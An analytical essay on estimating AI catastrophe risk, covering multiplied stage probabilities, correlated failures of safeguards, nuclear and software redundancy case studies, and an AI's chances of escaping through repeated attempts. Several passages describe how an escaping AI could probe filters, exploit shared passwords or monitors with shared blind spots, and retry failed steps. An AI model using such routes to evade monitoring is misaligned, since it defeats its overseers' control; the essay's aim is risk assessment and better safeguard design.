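jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, went through the charges one by one. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post explained. For example, his figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business was the chance of that happening even though society hadn't collapsed. He had considered another route, reviving the body physically instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, but put its chance of success under 0.1%. And he wasn't a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability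 would make him sign up.

He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and take them all into account, and called this a reason to take such predictions much less seriously. His first version also had so many catch-all categories that it gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", a problem he says he later fixed.

jefftk also complained that two examples are too few to judge a method by. That seems right, especially since nobody yet knows whether cryonics works and a good forecaster's 2% events should still happen one time in fifty. His own evidence is that businesses routinely use the method to predict what share of people will go through every step towards becoming customers. But a business can count how many people complete each step, and it soon finds out if its estimate was wrong. Nobody has counts like that for an AI catastrophe, so the estimator has to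 imagine the later stages, which is where Yudkowsky expects the trouble.

### Why multiply at all?

By the chain rule, if every factor is right, the product is right, however many factors there are. Someone who objects that an estimate multiplies too many stages therefore needs to point to a factor that is too low or a condition that the catastrophe doesn't need.

Giving a single number for the entire scenario avoids some of these mistakes but makes others harder to see. Someone who says "30%" may not have noticed that the scenario requires an AI that tries to escape, a developer that fails to stop it, and a world that can't contain the harm. People who disagree with the 30% also can't tell which of these conditions to argue about. If one person says 1% and another says 30%, and both write down a probability for each condition, they may find that they disagree only about whether an AI would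 try to escape.

Doing the calculation in more than one way helps catch mistakes. The estimator can merge the list into two or three conditions and see if the answer changes, or ask how likely each condition is to fail. Someone who gives 80% to "nobody stops it in time" and 40% to "somebody stops it in time" has made a mistake, since the two should add up to 100%, but may only notice it after answering both questions.

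### One unknown fact behind several stages

Suppose, again for illustration, that a catastrophe needs five stages and that each looks 50% likely by itself. If the stages are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%.

Now suppose that every stage depends on one fact you don't know. If the fact is true, each stage has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is false, each has a 10% chance. You think the fact is as likely to be true as false, so each stage still looks 50% likely by itself. But the chance of all five is now

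0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The table shows where the extra probability comes from.

| Stage | Probability by itself | Probability given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far | Chance of getting this far if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 30% | 3% |

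Nearly all the updating happens early. After one stage you should be 90% sure that the fact is true, and after two, nearly 99%. Someone who writes 50% in every row hasn't learned anything from the earlier stages.

In an AI catastrophe, the unknown fact might be how capable the AI is or how careless its developer is. (Several safeguards can also fail from a single technical cause, which raises the joint probability in the same way.)

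The increase from 3% to 30% depends on the fact having a huge effect on every stage. If each stage has a 70% chance when the fact is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the chance of all five is 8.5%. With 60% and 40%, it is 4.4%. So pointing out that the stages are correlated doesn't justify a much higher estimate until someone says what they have in common and how strongly it affects each one.

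Dependence can also make a catastrophe less probable. The AI systems most likely to attempt an escape might be the reckless ones, which are also bad at hiding. If so, learning that an AI has tried to escape should lower your estimate of the chance that it goes unnoticed. The hidden fact also weakens the argument from many routes. If any one of the five stages were enough for a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be 97% if the stages were independent, but about 70% with the hidden fact.

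### How people judge combined events

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people judge the probability of events with several parts. Most used students and simple problems, so they are indirect evidence about AI forecasts, but they make it hard to believe that people always underestimate these probabilities.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red, so it had a 50% chance of winning. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48%. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning.

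The usual explanation is that people start from the 90% or the 10% and don't adjust enough. If they judge AI scenarios the same way, they will overestimate the chance of a long escape story in which every step sounds likely, which supports the critic. They will also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely routes leads to catastrophe, which supports the critic's opponents.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) documented a more blatant error, the *conjunction fallacy*, which is rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. They described a woman called Linda, who was bright and outspoken and had been concerned about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist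 bank teller is also a bank teller.

In another of their experiments, in 1982, they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that this would happen *and* the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which seems to have made it more believable. A detailed story about how an AI escapes could seem more likely than it is for the same reason, which would push estimates of AI risk too high.

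Judging cases separately also raises their total probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked 120 Stanford students how likely various causes were for a random death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave them 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Listing many routes to catastrophe will therefore make it seem more probable, and listing many ways for an escape to fail will make it seem less probable.

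Conversely, people underestimate the probability of cases that nobody lists. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start, and gave some of them a version with several main branches missing. Those people should have raised the probability of "all other problems" about sixfold to cover the missing branches, but they only about doubled it. An AI estimate that spells out one route and puts the rest under "other" is probably too low for the same reason. A scenario that never mentions how the AI's plan might fail will probably seem too likely.

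MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether decomposition makes estimates of quantities, not probabilities, more accurate. Their 280 participants made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, some directly and some by estimating the parts and multiplying. Decomposition helped when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure of. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. People are unsure about an AI catastrophe, but decomposition works best when they know more about the parts than about the total, and it isn't clear that they do here.

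None of this contradicts Yudkowsky. People who judge a complete story by feel tend to overestimate its probability, while people who assign a middling probability to every stage and multiply can greatly underestimate it. Knowing how someone reached an estimate therefore helps in deciding which mistake to look for.

### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Most of these problems came up in a recent dispute about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like current methods. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. He based this estimate on five things that could prevent that outcome.

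| What could prevent the catastrophe | His probability, if everything above fails | Chance that nothing so far has prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut the AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

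"Ordinary training" here mostly means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Bentham's Bulldog originally set the last probability in the middle column at 30%. He lowered it after learning that advanced models might soon run on a home computer, and this change raised his total from 2.3% to 2.6%. He separately gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

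He expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He answered that each probability already assumes that the earlier barriers failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thinks Silver's case was different because if Trump survived three stages, he would very likely survive the rest. By contrast, he doesn't think everyone is nearly guaranteed to die even if people build misaligned AI and get no warning.

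Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that calling your probabilities conditional doesn't mean you have updated. He accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list.

Harms's most convincing example is the pair of stages about alignment. An estimate of how likely better methods are to work has to assume that ordinary training has already failed. But Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about better methods partly because developers can direct an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and train it in many environments, which sounds like more ordinary training. Another of his reasons is that people could read the AI's written reasoning and notice it plotting. Harms replies that noticing a plot doesn't fix the AI, and if it leads people to shut the AI down, it belongs to the near-miss stage. Counting the same reason for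 hope at two stages makes the final risk estimate too low.

Harms also asks why these are two stages, since merging them would give a 91% chance that alignment works one way or the other. Merging them is a useful check because 91% sounds much more confident than two separate estimates of 70%.

Harms is less convincing about the near miss. He says the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, so he considers 60% insanely overconfident. He is deliberately using Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic against him, but Harms's own objection applies to the result. People who have already noticed a dangerous AI and united against it are probably in a good position to win. If each step had a chance of just 90%, given the ones before, the total would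 be back to about 60%.

The missing alternatives Harms mentions are deliberate misuse, a single rogue AI among many aligned ones, a gradual loss of human control, and dangers nobody has thought of. The separate 8% from Bentham's Bulldog covers at least misuse. The others could add to the total, though Harms doesn't say by how much.

#### Uncertainty about every step

A commenter on the review objected that mistakes in the stage estimates would be correlated, so Bentham's Bulldog shouldn't combine them as if they were independent. In one sense he hadn't, because he meant them as conditional probabilities. But the objection still has force if the same optimism affected all five guesses. Suppose there is an even chance that his figures are right, and an even chance that he was too optimistic and the catastrophe really gets past the five barriers with probabilities of 90%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%.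 The second set multiplies to 20.4%. Averaging that with 2.6% gives 11.5%, more than four times his estimate. (The second set is invented for illustration.)

Bentham's Bulldog recognises something like this. He notes that someone whose estimate is 1% should raise it if they come to think 30% might be right, even if they think 0% is four times as likely to be right as 30%. He also worries that people he respects give much higher numbers than he does. He responds that if you take an outside view of each step, relying on general experience and other people's opinions, you will be unsure about many of the steps and the product of their probabilities will still be low. He gives the example of someone who finds the details too hard to judge, puts 50% on each of the five steps and ends up at about 3%.

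This seems the weakest part of his defence. Someone who says 50% out of ignorance should revise that estimate quickly as the stages go by, and the hidden-fact example shows that the right answer could then be 30%.

Harms makes the same point by reversing the argument. In the reversed version, humanity has to survive superintelligence this year, then next year, and so on for a century. Nobody knows much about 2093, so 99% might sound reasonable for surviving that year, given survival until then. Using 99% for all hundred years gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The 63% is as badly founded as the 3%, but it is pessimistic. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses the same reversal in lists of alternative routes.

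#### Concessions and a shorter list

Both men made concessions. Bentham's Bulldog had argued for ordinary training partly on the grounds that existing AI models are nice and friendly. When Harms challenged him privately with examples of antisocial behaviour, he agreed that the models weren't so much nice as lacking in agency. That makes their behaviour weaker evidence about future systems that pursue their own goals.

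Harms objected that developers may not use RLHF to build superintelligence. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, 1a3orn pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had defined the stage as "roughly the methods we're currently using" and used RLHF only as a label. Harms agreed that his argument had been too narrow and added a note saying so. Another commenter thought Harms had read the review fairly, because some of what it says doesn't make sense if other methods are substituted for RLHF.

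Another commenter pointed out that survival requires only one barrier to hold. This is correct, and Bentham's Bulldog set up his list this way. But it doesn't establish how likely any barrier is to hold, or whether two of them are really the same barrier.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might be fine. He thinks anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply 2.9%, slightly below that threshold, which would make him 97% confident that misaligned AI won't kill or disempower everyone if somebody builds superintelligence. He might be happy to defend that, but if he would have said 85% when asked directly, at least one of his five numbers needs to change.

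## When several safeguards fail from one cause

The critique's second claim was that several things must go wrong at the developer together. If each safeguard rarely fails, and the failures are independent, the chance of all of them failing at once is tiny. Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and their software have long been tempted to multiply failure probabilities this way. When they tested the assumption of independence, they mostly found it was wrong, because backups tend to share something that can break them all.

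A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards or components from one shared cause. Three smoke alarms that run off the mains give less protection than three independent alarms would, because one power cut disables all three. The power cut links the alarms whatever anyone believes about them, whereas the hidden fact in the last section linked the stages through what the estimator didn't know.

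### The beta-factor model

The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to put this into numbers. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the probability that two fail together is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is two separate failures that happen to coincide.

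Suppose each of two safeguards fails 1% of the time, and β, the share of those failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%. The shared cause then disables both safeguards 0.1% of the time, and separate failures coincide another 0.0081% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). Both safeguards therefore fail about once in 925 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. Adding a third safeguard barely helps, because the shared cause disables that one too. All three fail about once in 1,000 cases, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

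The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. These figures are also illustrative.

| Share of failures from a common cause (β) | Two safeguards fail together | Three safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

If two safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, a β of 1% (the share of failures that come from a common cause) roughly doubles the chance that they fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and β is still 1%, they fail together about eleven times as often as independence predicts. Multiplying the failure probabilities is a good approximation only when β is much smaller than p, the chance that each safeguard fails, so more reliable safeguards need a smaller β for the approximation to hold.

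The second safeguard is still well worth having. With a β of 10%, it cuts the failure rate to about a ninth of the rate with only one.

### A candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the temporary seal around the cables, and a draught pulled the fire through to the other side. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) reports that the workers fought the fire on their side and apparently didn't realise it was spreading beyond the wall. By the time anyone noticed, it had badly damaged cables that controlled two reactors.

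The fire burned for about seven and a half hours. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) recounts that it disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and many of those for the other. The plant had two sets of safety equipment so that one could take over if the other failed, but the fire damaged control cables for both. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International adds that lights on the control panel gave wrong readings, so it was harder for the operators to tell what still worked.

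A precaution meant to protect backup safety systems prolonged the fire that was destroying them at Browns Ferry. Regulators had feared that water would cause short circuits and disable the backups, so they encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide extinguishers in electrical areas. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that workers didn't get permission to use water until more than six hours after the fire started.

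Neither reactor melted down. The operators lowered the pressure in the first reactor and cooled it with pumps that weren't part of the emergency system. The critic can fairly point out that an analysis that counted only the official safeguards would have missed the one that worked. People with enough time and knowledge can often improvise, and an estimate of AI risk should leave some room for that.

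### How often pumps fail together

Nuclear engineers also count common-cause failures, which gives a rough idea of realistic values for β. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 1.07% of failure-to-start events in pairs of motor-driven pumps at US plants disable both pumps. Each of those events is a failure for both pumps, so about 2% of each pump's failures are shared. With that β in the worked example, two safeguards would fail together about once in 3,250 cases. That is much better than once in 925, but still three times more often than if they failed independently.

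The share depends on what went wrong. It is 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for failures caused by the pumps' environment, which makes sense because two pumps in the same room are exposed to the same heat and debris.

The beta-factor model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because many shared causes do only partial damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights* (2003) covers 138 common-cause events among the generators that supply a plant when it loses outside power. Of these, 22 were complete failures, 42 were almost complete, and 74 were partial.

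Common-cause failures have also become rarer. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year in US plants between 1997 and 2001, and 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Complete failures fell from 5.0 to 0.5 a year. β may not have fallen, since ordinary failures may have become rarer as well. But the decline suggests that an industry can make common-cause failures much less frequent if it keeps records and works on the problem for decades.

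AI developers don't have decades of records on thousands of similar safeguards, so any β for their safeguards is a guess. There's no particular reason to expect it to be as low as the figure for pumps.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two pumps can wear out at different times, but software fails because somebody made a mistake. *N-version programming* relies on the assumption that different programmers will make different mistakes. Several people or teams separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

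In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to read radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million randomly generated cases and checked the answers against another program that had already passed several million tests.

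The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

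Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Forgetting this made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed this way about 0.02% of the time overall, but every time the second program did.

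Two programs could fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson later wrote that some of the mistakes behind the joint failures seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same unusual inputs exposed them. They developed this point with Susan Brilliant in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). Checking two AI monitors for the same bug is therefore not enough, because a strange enough situation might defeat both for different reasons.

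#### The argument that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students said the experiment had measured a casual programming process rather than the rigorous one they recommended. In their own experiment, programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this was the wrong thing to count. Voting compares the programs' outputs, so what matters is how often they fail together, and Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested this. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did test it, using 20 programs from four universities and a method closely related to UCLA's. That team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed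 independently. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, so their account of the dispute isn't neutral, but the NASA result seems hard to attribute to sloppy programming.

They acknowledged their experiment's limits. The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and everyone was solving the same problem, so the result might not extend to other software.

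Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases and a group of three voting together failed in 0.004%, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. Someone who assumed independence and multiplied the individual failure rates would have expected the group to fail only about once in a million cases. It actually failed more than 30 times as often, so they would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

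N-version programming has recently become cheap to try. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle, and that people are now experimenting with using language models to write many versions of a program. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Slices from the same cheese

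People who work on AI safety often answer worries about a single safeguard with *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. The usual picture is the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

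The Swiss cheese picture explains well why one failure usually isn't enough, but it leaves out how often the holes line up and why. Neighbouring slices from the same cheese have holes in much the same places, whereas holes in slices from different cheeses would line up only by luck. The picture also leaves out how safeguards affect each other. For example, an engineer may check alerts less carefully because another safeguard is supposed to catch whatever the engineer misses.

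Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlated failure matters for AI safety. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

They then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave well against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early on to pretend to share human goals. By their analysis, five of the seven conditions could defeat RLHF. Those five and a sixth, collusion between AI systems, could also defeat two related techniques, one that replaces human feedback with AI feedback and one that has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Using all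 three techniques together might therefore add much less safety than it seems to.

The paper also describes a more promising pair of safeguards. One has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and the other reads and alters a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. The only failure condition they clearly share is that the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way.

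These are the researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory. They don't give a value for β. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition could still fail in different cases. The paper also leaves out monitoring, one of the safeguards the critic most relies on to catch an escape.

### What an AI developer's safeguards might share

A common-cause failure needs a shared cause and something that carries it to several components. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) calls the second a coupling mechanism. At Browns Ferry, the fire was the shared cause and the cable routes were the coupling mechanism. The following examples are invented, but something like them could happen at an AI company.

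Suppose the network filter, the activity log and the shutdown tool all accept the same administrator's password. An AI that finds the password can switch off all three, though the critic might count them as three safeguards that all have to fail. A configuration file that many systems read creates the same problem, since one wrong line could loosen permissions on all of them.

People can be a shared cause too. If the same small team writes the filter, the monitor and the tests for both in the week before a launch, the deadline will affect all three. The team may also have one idea of what an attack looks like and build every safeguard around it, much as several of the students forgot the same case.

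Using one copy of a model to watch another is perhaps the clearest case. Both copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so a trick that gets past one may well get past the other. Adding ten more copies wouldn't help much with those blind spots. After its Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that controls need to be independent of each other.

Shared causes can also work against the AI. If an escaped model has copies running on ten rented servers, a single failure could still stop them all, because the copies might depend on one stolen payment account or share a bug that shuts them down at the same time. Someone who argues that copying makes an escape hard to stop is also assuming that the copies fail independently, and should say what the copies don't share.

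### When something is looking for the holes

An AI system that is trying to escape can look for the weakest point, unlike a fire, which spreads to whatever is next to it. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what will happen.

Knight and Leveson drew their million test cases at random, and only two of those cases made eight programs fail at once. An attacker who knew about those two cases could use one of them every time, and the programs' reliability on ordinary inputs would offer no protection.

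Even independent safeguards can give less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose that each of two filters misses 1% of harmful actions, independently of the other. A harmful action chosen at random gets past both once in 10,000 times, so an AI trying different actions would need about 10,000 tries on average. It would need fewer if it could tell which filter stopped it. If it could also change what the second filter sees without alerting the first, it could get past the first in about 100 tries, keep that part fixed, and get past the second in about 100 more. Similarly, a four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 40 tries if each wheel clicks at the right digit.

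The critic can reply that searching is risky because every failed try might alert somebody. If each failure has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the AI has only about a 13% chance of getting through 200 of them unnoticed. The reply is good if the AI has to test the real safeguards. It is weaker if the AI can read their source code or practise on a copy, since it could then do most of its searching unseen.

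A monitor's record during ordinary use is weak evidence of how it would perform during an escape attempt. A monitor that catches 99% of accidental rule-breaking might catch far less of the deliberate rule-breaking by an AI that has studied it.

### Making safeguards independent

Engineers can design safeguards to be independent and then check that they are, so the critic doesn't have to assume it. In 1980 the NRC began requiring plants to separate the cables of safety equipment from those of its backups, either by running them far enough apart that one fire was unlikely to reach both or by wrapping one set in material that would outlast the fire. A 1981 NRC staff position addresses plant areas where the staff still lacked adequate assurance that one fire wouldn't damage both sets of shutdown systems.

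Aircraft designers do this more systematically through common-cause analysis, which usually has three parts. *Zonal analysis* looks through the aircraft area by area for systems close enough to damage each other. *Particular-risks analysis* takes one event at a time, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or a fire, and traces everything it could affect. *Common-mode analysis* checks whether supposedly independent systems share a design error, supplier, software or maintenance procedure. Knight and Leveson mention a crash that shows why this is necessary. One mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

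An AI company could ask much the same questions. It could list the safeguards that run on the same server, trace what one stolen password would give access to, and check whether several safeguards depend on one model or one team. These checks wouldn't prove that the safeguards are independent, but they would probably find the worst shared weaknesses, and a critic could cite the results.

It also helps to decide in advance what happens when two safeguards disagree. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used two different programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew to land with backup procedures. A railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs' outputs differed. An AI developer could pause a system whenever either of two monitors flags an action, so that a dangerous action gets through only if both miss it.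 This would cause more false alarms, and people under a deadline may be tempted to turn the rule off.

### What would justify multiplying

Testing the safeguards together would give the most direct evidence. Suppose a developer stages 10,000 escape attempts against two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards should fail in about one attempt, while if β is 10%, both should fail in about eleven. The test could easily tell these apart, provided that the people staging the attempts know how both safeguards work and look for ways past them, because random attempts would reveal little about how the safeguards perform against deliberate ones.

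Testing can't establish extremely small failure probabilities, though. To be 95% confident that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million cases, a developer would need about three million tests with no joint failures. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence between software versions at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either. A critic who multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards to get one in a billion is therefore relying on an assumption of independence that nobody can test.

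When a plant's poor performance causes one component to fail, the NRC also raises its estimate of the chance that the matching components will fail from the same problem. An AI developer that finds a hole in one monitor should likewise assume a higher chance that its other monitors have the same hole until it has checked them.

Without evidence like this, the critic can still make an estimate by trying several values of β. Suppose each of three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing against a capable AI. The chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they fail independently, about 1.1% if β is 10%, and about 3% if β is 30%. A critic who accepts an estimate between 1% and 3% doesn't have to claim that the safeguards are independent, but one who argues for 0.1% has to show that they share almost no causes of failure.

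## Crashes, retries and the first attempt

An AI could escape later even if a critic is right that its first attempt would almost certainly fail. An *attempt* is one try at an escape or at a later step. A failed attempt doesn't always lead anyone to stop the system, and if nobody does, the AI can try again.

### The chance of succeeding eventually

Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that it fails in a way that stops the system for good. Otherwise the attempt fails and the system repeats it, with the same s and d as before. With no limit on the number of attempts, the probability E of eventual success is

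E = s + (1 − s − d) × E

because a system that fails and carries on is back where it started. Solving this for E gives

E = s / (s + d)

The table keeps s at 1% and varies d. The figures are illustrative.

| Chance that an attempt fails for good (d) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 4% | 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 50% | 2% | 2 |
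| 99% | 1% | 1 |

The first attempt fails 99% of the time in every row, but the chance of eventual success could still be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%. The critique therefore depends on how often a failure prevents another attempt.

No AI gets unlimited attempts, but it may not need very many. If d is 4%, its chance of succeeding is 8% with ten attempts and 18% with fifty, close to the 20% it would have with unlimited attempts.

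Uncertainty about d tends to raise the AI's estimated chance of success. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should average the two results, 50% and 2%, to get 26%. Averaging the two values of d before applying the formula wrongly gives less than 4%. So a critic who is only fairly confident that developers would stop the AI after a failure can't use the 2% figure.

### Which failures are final

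Most crashes and broken file transfers don't prevent a retry by themselves, because the original AI is still running on its developer's machines. A fault would be final if it destroyed the only working copy or if, for example, the AI locked itself out of the one account it had access to.

A fault can also become final because somebody notices it. An AI that brings down a service other people are using, as agents did in July 2026, gives them a reason to investigate. This is the critic's best argument for a high d, but it depends much more on the developer's monitoring than on the fault, since the same crash might wake up an engineer or be one of a thousand error messages that nobody reads.

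If a developer catches an AI, fixes the weakness it tried to use and restarts the same model the following week, that is a failure followed by a repeat. The failure counts towards d only if the developer retires the model or changes whatever made it try. Even then, the developer has stopped only one system, and a system at another company starts with its own s and d.

### Learning on both sides

The formula assumes that s and d never change, but both sides can learn from a failure. Start again with an s of 1% and a d of 4%, which give a 20% chance of eventual success. If the AI gets better each time, so that s is 2% on the second attempt, 3% on the third and so on, that chance rises to 63%. If the developer gets better instead, and d goes up by four points each time, it falls to about 6%. If both happen together, the answer is 20% again, because s is still a quarter of d on every attempt.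 (These figures are also illustrative.)

Developers and AIs will both learn from failed escapes, so anyone who cites this learning as a reason for worry or reassurance has to argue that one will learn faster than the other.

The AI can learn from failures that the developer never detects. But the developer can read the logs at leisure, test fixes on copies of the model, and hear about failures at other companies. The AI may not even remember its last attempt, since separate runs of a model usually share no memory unless one leaves notes for the next.

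### A hundred steps

Retries matter just as much within a single attempt. If an escape takes 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of working, all of them work about 37% of the time. If the AI can retry each step once, with the same 99% chance and independent of the first try, a step fails only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of getting through all 100 steps rises to 99%.

The AI can retry a failed step only if it notices the failure and can undo it. For example, it can't take back a suspicious message sent to the wrong person. If it can retry only half of its failed steps, the chance of finishing drops to about 60%.

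The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this kind of persistence with a simulated network attack that has 32 steps. AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, those results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, counting any recoveries as successes. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the overall rate. With only ten runs each month, the 95% intervals are roughly 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May, so luck could explain the difference.

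A failed run also had no consequences for the AI, because the testers started another. The test is therefore evidence about s, and a critic who relies on a high d can accept it.

### Time horizons

The longest series of measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it is predicted to succeed in 50% of attempts. The *80% time horizon* is defined the same way for an 80% success rate.

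In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The model could finish a twelve-hour task half the time but still failed about one in five tasks of roughly an hour, which is more or less what the engineering critic would expect.

These numbers are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks, often had to guess how long they would take a person, and found that the newest models could already do most of the tasks. Small choices therefore change the estimates a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 12-hour estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

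#### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. In his model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. This is a constant *hazard rate*, and it works like radioactive decay. If the 50% horizon is T, the chance of completing a task of length t is

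P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

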